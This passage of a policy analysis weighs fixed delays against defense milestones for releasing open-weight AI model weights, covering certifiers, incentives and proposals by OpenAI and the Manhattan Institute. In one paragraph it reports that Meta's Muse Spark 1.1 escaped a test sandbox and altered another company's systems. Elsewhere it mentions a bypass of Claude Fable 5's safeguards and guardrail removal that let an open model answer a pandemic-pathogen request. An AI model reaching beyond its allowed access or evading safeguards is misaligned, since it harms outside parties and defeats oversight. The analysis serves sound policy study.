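| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | August 2026: planned | No date | Published on 15 October 2026 with extra safety training |
| Mistral Large 4 | 6 October 2026: in three weeks | 27 October 2026 | Improved version published on 29 October 2026 |

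Of these companies, only OpenAI gave safety as the reason for its wait. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that on 12 July chief executive Sam Altman postponed the release to allow more tests of "high-risk areas" and did not know how long they would take. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw it later. The company published the weights about three weeks after the original date.

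xAI's promises are harder to judge because the condition kept changing. When Grok 3 came out in February 2025, TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* described a plan to open each model once xAI had completed the next one. The company took about six more months to publish Grok 2.5. At that point Musk expected to open Grok 3 in roughly six months, as Dey (2025), in *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*, reported. But xAI had launched Grok 4 in July, so under the original plan Grok 3 was already due.

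In February 2026, as the six months ran out, Musk answered "Yes" when someone asked whether Grok 3 would become openly available. TechBriefly's *elon musk confirms xai will open source grok 3 model* (2026) treated this as confirmation of the earlier pledge and described xAI's practice as opening a model after its successor has stabilised. The trigger for release could therefore be the completion of the next model, its stability, or the passing of six months. Outsiders can check only the six-month deadline, and by that measure Grok 3 was more than nine months overdue in December.

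When companies missed a promised date, they published late, which is safer for defenders than publishing early. But the record covers only a few voluntary promises, half of them from one company, and nobody could penalise a developer for breaking them. It is therefore limited evidence of how a developer would behave under a legal minimum wait while a rival was about to publish.

None of these promises required anyone to build a specific defense before the release. OpenAI used its extra weeks to test its model. Mistral used the preview for more training and worked with cybersecurity companies to evaluate how well the model could reproduce and patch flaws. That evaluation may help those companies later, but it does not repair anyone's software. A developer can therefore keep to a fixed delay without any improvement in defenses, and people may not notice because the rule doesn't require anyone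 to measure them.

A short delay can also end before important facts about the model are public. During a security test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a configuration error by the outside testing company Irregular let the model reach the internet, where it altered another company's internal systems. MacCarthy notes that Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, 27 days after it opened the model to developers. Mistral's weights came out 23 days after the preview began, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks. If Meta had published the weights on either schedule, anyone could have downloaded the model before Meta disclosed the incident.

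### Declaring the milestone met

A milestone requires someone to decide that the evidence is good enough, and the developer usually has the most information and the most to gain. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, describe how OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss. The company fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, tested it, and concluded that it was no more dangerous than existing models. Petropoulos and colleagues find this superficially sensible but object that OpenAI judged the model by its own framework, without outside oversight, and against a standard that changes over time. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

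Comparing each new model with existing ones is a serious problem, because the test gets easier to pass each time somebody publishes another model. Suppose evaluators cannot detect a difference of 5 percent or less, and each of ten successive models is 5 percent more dangerous than the last. All ten pass, but the tenth is 63 percent more dangerous than the model the series started from (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A fixed reference point would prevent this, but it would also forbid some releases that add little to what people can already download, which is why developers prefer a moving one.

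Meta also judged its own release. It wrote the framework, ran the evaluation and announced that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds. It published detailed results alongside the weights and promised a full evaluation report "soon". An outsider who finds a mistake in that report will be too late to prevent the release.

OpenAI and Meta were assessing their own models, which they could test as much as they liked. A developer certifying that a defense milestone had been met would have the same interest in a favourable answer but much worse information, because it cannot inspect a hospital's computers or a DNA supplier's order records.

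### Counting plans as defenses

One reply to the blog post *Thoughts on open source AI* warns that people will accept a plan in place of a working defense. The post compares its protocol to the disclosure of weaknesses in SHA-1, an old hashing method, which gave people 90 days to stop using it. The commenter doubts that dangerous AI capabilities will have such convenient fixes. The only adequate protection against engineered pathogens might be something nobody would accept, such as monitoring the whole internet. People who badly want to release a model would then propose an unrealistic defense and argue that four years is surely enough to build it. After four years the defense would clearly not exist, and they would push for the release anyway.

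The protocol forbids this, because the weights stay closed until society is robust against the harms. But the commenter's objection is about what people would do, and an estimate can easily become a deadline once investors and customers have planned around it. The commenter gives no case of this happening, but the American DNA screening policy shows how it could. The policy came out 15 months late, so a developer that had scheduled its release for the official date would have published the weights more than a year before the policy existed.

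The commenter also disputes the post's assumption of a two-year lag. Such a lag gives society the same two years to prepare for every new danger, whether or not anyone can build the defense in that time. This objection is stronger now that the lag in hacking skill is only months. It does not favor a fixed delay over a milestone, though, because neither rule stops other developers from publishing.

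A third objection concerns the post's uncertainty. Its author endorsed the protocol only about halfway, mainly because evaluators might not anticipate all the new harms a model makes possible. The commenter replies that a plan with a 50 percent chance of resting on a false assumption may have almost no chance of being a good plan. That is too harsh if the model creates only one new danger, since evaluators who catch it half the time are better than no evaluators. But if it creates five, and evaluators have an independent 50 percent chance of spotting each, they will spot all five only about 3 percent of the time.

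### Choosing easy measures and moving the target

A developer can also choose a condition it knows it can meet. Earlier examples included counting only the systems a vendor can see, or asking whether DNA screening software has an update instead of whether suppliers refuse dangerous orders. The refusal rate in Mistral's announcement would be another tempting milestone. Mistral Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about hacking, averaged over prompts from three public tests, the highest rate the company measured among open models. The figure is precise and anyone can try to reproduce it, but users can remove the refusal behavior once they have the weights.

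The underlying skill remains. Mistral Large 4 also scored 51 percent on an index that measures whether a model can find flaws, prove that they are real and patch them. The first two abilities are as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The model would have qualified for release under a milestone based on refusals even at the preview stage, when its refusal rate was already 95 percent.

A developer that chose its condition badly may later want to change it, and outsiders can have trouble telling whether a developer has met a condition or relaxed it. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 only a week after reporting that it had yet to develop the necessary safeguards. The company may have finished the work, but nobody else could verify this because it had not published a test that the safeguards would have to pass.

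Some changes to the condition are justified, so banning all of them would go too far. When Anthropic removed duplicates from its count of reported flaws in November, the share with a fix rose without any new patches, but the new number was more accurate. Sentinel Bio was revising the strategy behind its DNA screening targets within six months. It would be more practical for the developer to publish the condition before the closed deployment begins and for the certifier to decide on later changes, publishing the old result next to the new one.

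### Who gains from yes and who gains from no

A developer of open-weight models benefits from early approval because it wants customers to build on its model before a rival releases one, and the model loses value with every month of waiting. At the false-certification rates calculated earlier, even a few undeserved approvals could cancel a milestone's advantage over a one-year delay.

A developer that sells only closed access may gain if a model's weights are never approved for release, because published weights would give its customers a cheaper alternative. It could lobby the certifier or affect the measurements directly. Suppose maintainers have fixed 950 of 1,000 reported flaws, and this 95 percent coverage meets the milestone. A rival with a strong model then reports 200 more genuine flaws. Coverage drops to 79 percent, and the release has to wait. The reports are useful, and a certifier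 could hardly ask the rival to keep them secret. Counting only flaws reported before a cut-off date would prevent this delay, but it would also leave out real flaws that attackers could find with the published model.

Pressure can also affect which models get reviewed. MacCarthy thinks open-weight models were exempted from the American review partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The campaign was meant to counter suggestions by some officials that the government might restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy thinks it went too far, because arguments against banning open models don't justify exempting them from testing.

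Defenders have mixed motives too. Under a fixed delay, an operator that has not patched its systems by the release date faces more attackers from that day. Under a milestone, its slowness may keep the weights closed and spare it that risk, so it has less reason to hurry. How much this matters depends on how many defenders the rule counts. If the milestone needs all ten members of a group to be ready, any one of them can hold up the release. If it needs 95 percent of 10,000 operators, a single hospital's delay barely affects the date, so the hospital has nearly the same reason to prepare as under a fixed delay, although it doesn't know when the release will come.

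Stalling is the greatest danger when a milestone depends on a few large organisations, such as the leading DNA suppliers or the maintainers of one important program. Most probably wouldn't stall on purpose, but an overworked team with no penalty for lateness will put other work first, as software vendors did before Project Zero gave them deadlines.

### Who could certify the defenses?

In late 2026, no organisation had all four things a certifier needs: access to the model and to evidence about the defenses, enough skill to interpret both, independence from people who gain from the certification decision, and the power to stop a release.

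| Certifier | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to block open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full for the model, poor for most defenses | Strong on the model | None | Full, until it publishes |
| An auditor it hires | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the field | Weak while the developer chooses and pays | None, unless a contract or law provides it |
| A government institute | Usually voluntary before release, unrestricted afterwards | Strong on testing models, weaker on operators' systems | Independent of the companies, exposed to politics | None in the United States |
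| A sector body | Good for its members' defenses, poor for the model | Strong on the defense | Its members would pay for the defense | At most over its own members |

Hiring an auditor improves on self-certification mainly because a second team looks at the evidence. The developer still picks the team and makes the decision, as Thinking Machines did with its Inkling models. Outside testing also creates risks. In the Irregular incident, a mistake by the auditor let Meta's model out onto the internet. An auditor hired for a defense milestone would need access to records that belong to hospitals, software vendors and DNA suppliers, and the developer cannot grant that access.

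Government institutes have more independence. Britain's AISI and the American CAISI did not need permission to test Kimi K3 together once its weights were public, but by then they could not prevent its release. MacCarthy considers the American review of unreleased models voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten companies that refuse with export controls or other action. That pressure has no effect on open models, which the review apparently does not cover. MacCarthy wants Congress to make the reviews mandatory, extend them to open-weight models and ban any model that fails.

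Commentators disagree about whether a ban could work. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that a ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, because people share published weights around the world within minutes. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some criminals ignore the law, and that a ban could reach Hugging Face and the cloud companies from which most people get or run open models. Weights would still circulate underground. Offshore companies would also remain a gap, which MacCarthy hopes to close by cooperating with China and requiring companies to comply if they want to sell in the American market.

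Banning a model after its weights are published would probably keep most businesses from using it, and could hinder attackers who need rented servers to run a very large model. It would do little to stop an attacker who already has a copy and suitable hardware. For a rule about timing, the power to hold back the weights matters far more than the power to ban them after publication.

NIST's role in DNA synthesis screening comes closest to certifying a defense. If NIST gets the money to run its tests, they will give it real power over suppliers that want federally funded customers. But the new policy gives it no authority over AI models, and the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws has no authority over their release either.

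Sector bodies know the defenses best. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, for example, understand which orders are hard to judge. But they would be assessing their own work, and they could avoid the expense of a strict verdict by giving a lenient one, which would let a dangerous model out with the industry's approval. Petropoulos and colleagues point to two bodies with some distance from industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a scientific advisory board that regularly assesses how new technologies affect chemical weapons treaties, and NATO has a centre for cyber defense. They suggest that organisations like these exchange information with AI safety institutes, so that the institutes learn which threats matter in each field and the specialists learn early what new models can do. In their description, neither body's job includes deciding whether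 a company may publish a model.

Dividing the work would make better use of these strengths. A sector body could collect the measurements, a government institute could test the defense against the unreleased model, and an authority with legal power could apply the condition as written. The United States has parts of the first two arrangements, but no authority there can hold back open weights on these grounds.

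Until one can, an outside verdict matters only if the developer has agreed in advance to be bound by it. A developer could deposit a large sum that it loses if it publishes without the certificate. To guarantee that it will publish, it could leave an encrypted copy of the weights with one organisation and the key with another, with instructions to publish both on the agreed date or when the certifier approves. That would prevent a repeat of the Grok 3 delay, although every extra copy gives thieves another target.

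## Can a date and a milestone be combined?

A developer that commits to following an outside verdict still has to decide what happens if the verdict is negative or never comes. One option is to add a date to the rule. The table shows four ways to combine a date with a defense milestone of 95 percent patch coverage.

| Rule | When the weights come out | Who has to prove something | What a failed check causes |
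|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of the two | When coverage reaches 95 percent, or after a year at the latest | The developer, if it wants to publish before the year is up | The weights stay closed until the date, then come out anyway |
| Later of the two | When coverage reaches 95 percent, but not before a year has passed | The developer, with no time limit | The weights stay closed until a later check succeeds |
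| One extension | After six months, or after a year if coverage is too low at six months | Whoever wants to wait longer | Six more months, then release |
| Comparable model | When an equally capable open-weight model is already available | The developer | The wait continues |

Under three of these rules, if nobody carries out the check, the result is the same as a failed check, because the developer has no proof. But under the one-extension rule, if nobody measures coverage, nobody can show that it is too low, and the weights come out after six months. A cautious version of that rule would have to state that missing figures also trigger the extension.

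### The earlier or the later of the two

Commey's race can be extended to compare the earlier-of and later-of rules, though Commey does not make this calculation. With the baseline rates (*m* = 2.5 and *s* = 0.95 a year) and a date *t* of one year:

- Under the earlier-of rule, defenders must finish before the attackers and before the date, as with a fixed delay. They succeed 70 percent of the time. But the developer publishes as soon as they finish, so the average wait is (1 − exp(−*mt*))/*m*, or 0.37 years.
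- Under the later-of rule, the date cannot cut the defenders off, so they succeed *m*/(*m* + *s*) of the time, or 72 percent. The average wait is *t* + exp(−*mt*)/*m*, or about 1.03 years.

The later-of rule keeps the weights closed for eight months longer on average and gains 2 percentage points. The extra time achieves so little because defenders finish within the year in 92 percent of cases. Once they finish, they have either beaten the attackers or lost to them, and keeping the weights closed for the rest of the year cannot change that. The later-of rule does better only when neither side has finished after a year, which happens 3 percent of the time.

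If the certifier makes no mistakes, a milestone alone also succeeds 72 percent of the time, with an average wait of only 0.4 years, so adding a minimum wait delays release for almost no benefit. The comparison changes if the certifier sometimes issues false certificates.

| Share of certificates that are false | Earlier of | Later of | Milestone alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 72% | 72% |
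| One in ten | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| One in four | 58% | 71% | 58% |

If a certifier wrongly approves the defenses in March, the developer publishes in March under the earlier-of rule. Under the later-of rule, it has to wait until January, and by then the defenders have usually finished the work that was missing in March. The minimum wait also gives others time to find the mistake, though this helps only if the certifier can withdraw its approval.

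The result also depends on how quickly defenders and attackers work. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need four, the earlier-of rule succeeds only 35 percent of the time, because the date usually arrives before the defenders are ready. The later-of rule succeeds 67 percent of the time, with an average wait of 2.2 years. Biological defenses may be closer to this case than software defenses are, but only if other developers don't publish models with the same skill in the meantime. If attackers instead need an average of just three months, both rules succeed 11 percent of the time, and the later-of rule still has an average wait of 2.2 years.

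Under the earlier-of rule, the date is a backstop, and the formula helps somewhat in choosing it. At the baseline rates, moving the backstop from six months to seven adds about 3 percentage points to the defenders' chance, moving it from 12 to 13 adds 0.6, and moving it from 18 to 19 adds 0.1. A backstop much later than a year would protect few additional defenders, unless they work more slowly than Commey assumes.

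A backstop date also weakens the developer's incentive to help with the defenses. A developer that cannot publish until the defenses are ready has a reason to pay for patches or help hospitals install them. With a backstop date, it can wait instead, although helping would still let it publish sooner.

### A date that can move once

Under the one-extension rule, the certifier checks the defenses on a single known day. At the baseline rates, a six-month delay without an extension gives defenders a head start 60 percent of the time. Adding another six months if defenders aren't ready raises this to 70 percent, the same as a one-year delay. The average wait is 7.7 months, because defenders are ready at six months in 71 percent of cases.

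The rule also works fairly well with a lenient certifier. If the certifier wrongly passes a quarter of the defenses that aren't ready at six months, the chance of a head start falls by less than 3 points. The effect is small because the developer has only one chance at an undeserved pass, whereas under an ordinary milestone it can keep applying until someone approves.

An extension should state which condition is unmet and when the extension ends. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, describes a US export control directive against Anthropic, issued on 12 June 2026, that effectively suspended access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had told officials that it had found a way around the model's safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why or listing what had changed. A one-extension rule would have required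 officials to name the unmet condition on the first day and would have given the hold an end date.

Extensions also have to be rare enough for people to believe the original date. Google has extended Project Zero's deadline in fewer than 1 percent of cases. If AI developers extended theirs in 29 percent of cases, as the baseline rates imply, some defenders would probably plan for the later date from the start. That would lower *m* and make extensions even more frequent.

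### Waiting for a comparable open model

A developer could also wait until its release would give attackers nothing new. In the race, this means publishing when the substitute arrives. Defenders then have the same 72 percent chance as under a perfect milestone, because the developer never publishes before attackers have another route. At the baseline rates, the average wait is 12.6 months. This rule has an advantage over the other three because nobody has to measure patch coverage or order test DNA.

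In practice the wait could be much shorter. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports a September estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models are just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If a substitute takes 6.5 months on average, the defenders' chance falls to 58 percent, as calculated earlier. The rule doesn't help defenders who lose, and only ensures that this developer wasn't the one who gave attackers the capability.

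The certifier has to compare the new model with models that people can download. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier, including the company's own GPT-5, which came out two days later. So gpt-oss wasn't the strongest model in the world, but a monitored closed model is a poor substitute for weights that an attacker can modify in private. The certifier should also remove the safeguards from both models before comparing them, and test the skill that caused the delay.

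This rule also cannot work if every developer adopts it, because each would wait for another to publish a comparable model and all the weights would stay closed. Some developers, mostly Chinese, now publish without waiting, so an American developer could follow them. Its open-weight models would then never lead, at least in the skills the rule covers, but many American supporters of open weights want American models to lead.

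### The Manhattan Institute's trade

The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 plan, by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, combines a schedule with a test of the model. American laboratories want an antitrust safe harbor, a law that would protect them from liability when they cooperate against security threats such as Chinese companies stealing and distilling their models. Under the plan, any laboratory that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions had passed independent risk evaluations.

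The protection is useful to the laboratories because existing safe harbors, including the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial cover, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. *AI Pacing Agreements* covers agreements to slow AI development, which a court could treat as competitors agreeing to restrict output. An agreement between laboratories to withhold weights until a shared milestone is met could raise the same problem. In the earlier example with two rivals, persuading one to adopt the same milestone raised the defenders' chance from 56 to 71 percent, so a safe harbor that allowed such agreements could matter a good deal for defense. The plan describes cooperation on safety and against theft and distillation, but it is unclear whether agreed release conditions would count.

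The schedule is meant to help people who build on the models. American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so businesses can't plan around the next one, and the laboratories rarely publish even their older models. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones. In a New York Times article that the Hudson Institute excerpts, Hsu likewise argues that American companies should publish on a "dependable schedule" so that builders can count on the next model. The time that defenders need isn't part of either argument for a schedule.

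Neither the plan's summary nor the Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, the newsletter that announced the plan, gives an interval, but the plan's aims limit the choice. It calls for releases that are strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, are safe enough to publish, and don't threaten existing firms' intellectual property. It argues that all three are possible within a narrow zone. If Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, an American model delayed much longer than that would already be behind them. At Commey's baseline rates, a four-month delay would give defenders a head start only about half the time. A longer delay would help defenders but make the model less competitive with Chinese ones.

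The plan resembles the later-of rule in form, because a model has to reach its scheduled date and pass its evaluation. But the evaluation measures the model's risk, not the state of the defenses, so an unchanged model that fails in January will probably fail again in June. The developer's obvious response is to weaken the model or publish a smaller one. Even if hospitals installed every patch in the meantime, the release would come no sooner unless the evaluators took that progress into account.

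An evaluation could work as a defense milestone if it measured how much damage a model would cause given the defenses in place at the time. The same model could then fail in January and pass in June because operators had patched their systems. This would require the measurements of patching and screening that a certifier currently lacks.

The evaluators would also have to test the version of the model that attackers would use. MacCarthy's article for Tech Policy Press describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its guardrails removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, which shows that an evaluation with the guardrails in place can miss behavior that appears once someone removes them, though it doesn't show that the instructions would have worked.

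A laboratory that disliked the terms could decline the safe harbor and keep its weights closed. The plan therefore puts the most pressure on laboratories that want to cooperate with each other, and those laboratories may not have the most dangerous models.

### What a deadline does to an understaffed certifier

A backstop date can also apply to the certifier. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would examine the model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block the release. The developer would make that decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. CAISI would also have a legal deadline, whose length the proposal does not specify. If CAISI missed it for any reason, including a lack of staff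 or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that borrows the proposal's title, Khan (2026) considers this deadline central to the design. Developers need not wait for CAISI when it is overloaded, so the requirement is weakest when the evaluators are least able to cope. Khan accepts that the design serves a purpose by preventing one government office from blocking a company's access to its customers, but it also removes the only firm barrier to release.

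Suppose, for example, that 20 models a year need an evaluation and the certifier can complete only 12, one at a time, at about a month each. The queue then grows by two models every three months. If the deadline is 60 days, a model that arrives after the first three months will reach its deadline before anyone has begun to evaluate it. Over the long run, at least 8 of every 20 models will be released without a finished evaluation, even though the evaluation is legally mandatory.

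Khan suggests more funding or a different default, such as a time-limited extension when the evaluators are late. In the example, an automatic 60-day extension would postpone the problem for another three months, until four models were waiting. An extension can help the certifier through a temporary rush of releases, but it can't make up for a permanent shortage of staff. The certifier would need to hire more people, or evaluate the most dangerous models first and let the others be released without evaluation.

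Sexton gives CAISI's budget as $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. Khan expects that even with $100 million, the main difficulty would be hiring, because people who can evaluate frontier models can earn more at the companies that build them. A certifier for a defense milestone would need this expertise and much more, since it would also have to judge patching at hospitals or screening at DNA suppliers.

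If a late evaluation means release, companies have a reason to keep the certifier weak. A developer gains when CAISI is short of money, and it can add to the delay by providing access late or submitting several versions at once. OpenAI's wording does not exclude delays the developer causes. A better rule would start counting time toward the deadline once the certifier has working access, and pause the count whenever the developer fails to supply something. If a late evaluation instead keeps the weights closed, developers gain from a well-funded certifier, but people who oppose open weights can block releases by cutting its budget.

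These defaults matter more for weights than for a hosted model, which the developer can still correct or withdraw if CAISI finishes late. OpenAI's proposal relies on such corrections, along with incident reports and liability for severe harm. Khan points out that incident reporting doesn't fit open-weight models, because the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers. Anthropic's competing proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests, but only the power to block would be of much use for open weights.

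Like the existing American review, OpenAI's proposal might not require a new evaluation when a developer publishes the weights of a model that CAISI has already evaluated as a hosted system. A law could require one by treating the publication of weights as a separate release.

Sexton wants decisions to block or release a model to be time-bound and as reversible as possible. For open weights, only a decision to wait can be reversed. This favors one short extension over automatic release when a certifier is late. Long or repeated extensions could let an understaffed office keep every model closed without finding any of them dangerous.

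The existing review also has a time limit, 30 days, but outsiders can't tell what happens if officials miss it, because the framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) discussed it in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*. According to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A developer that went ahead after 30 days without a finished review would presumably risk only losing the government's favor.
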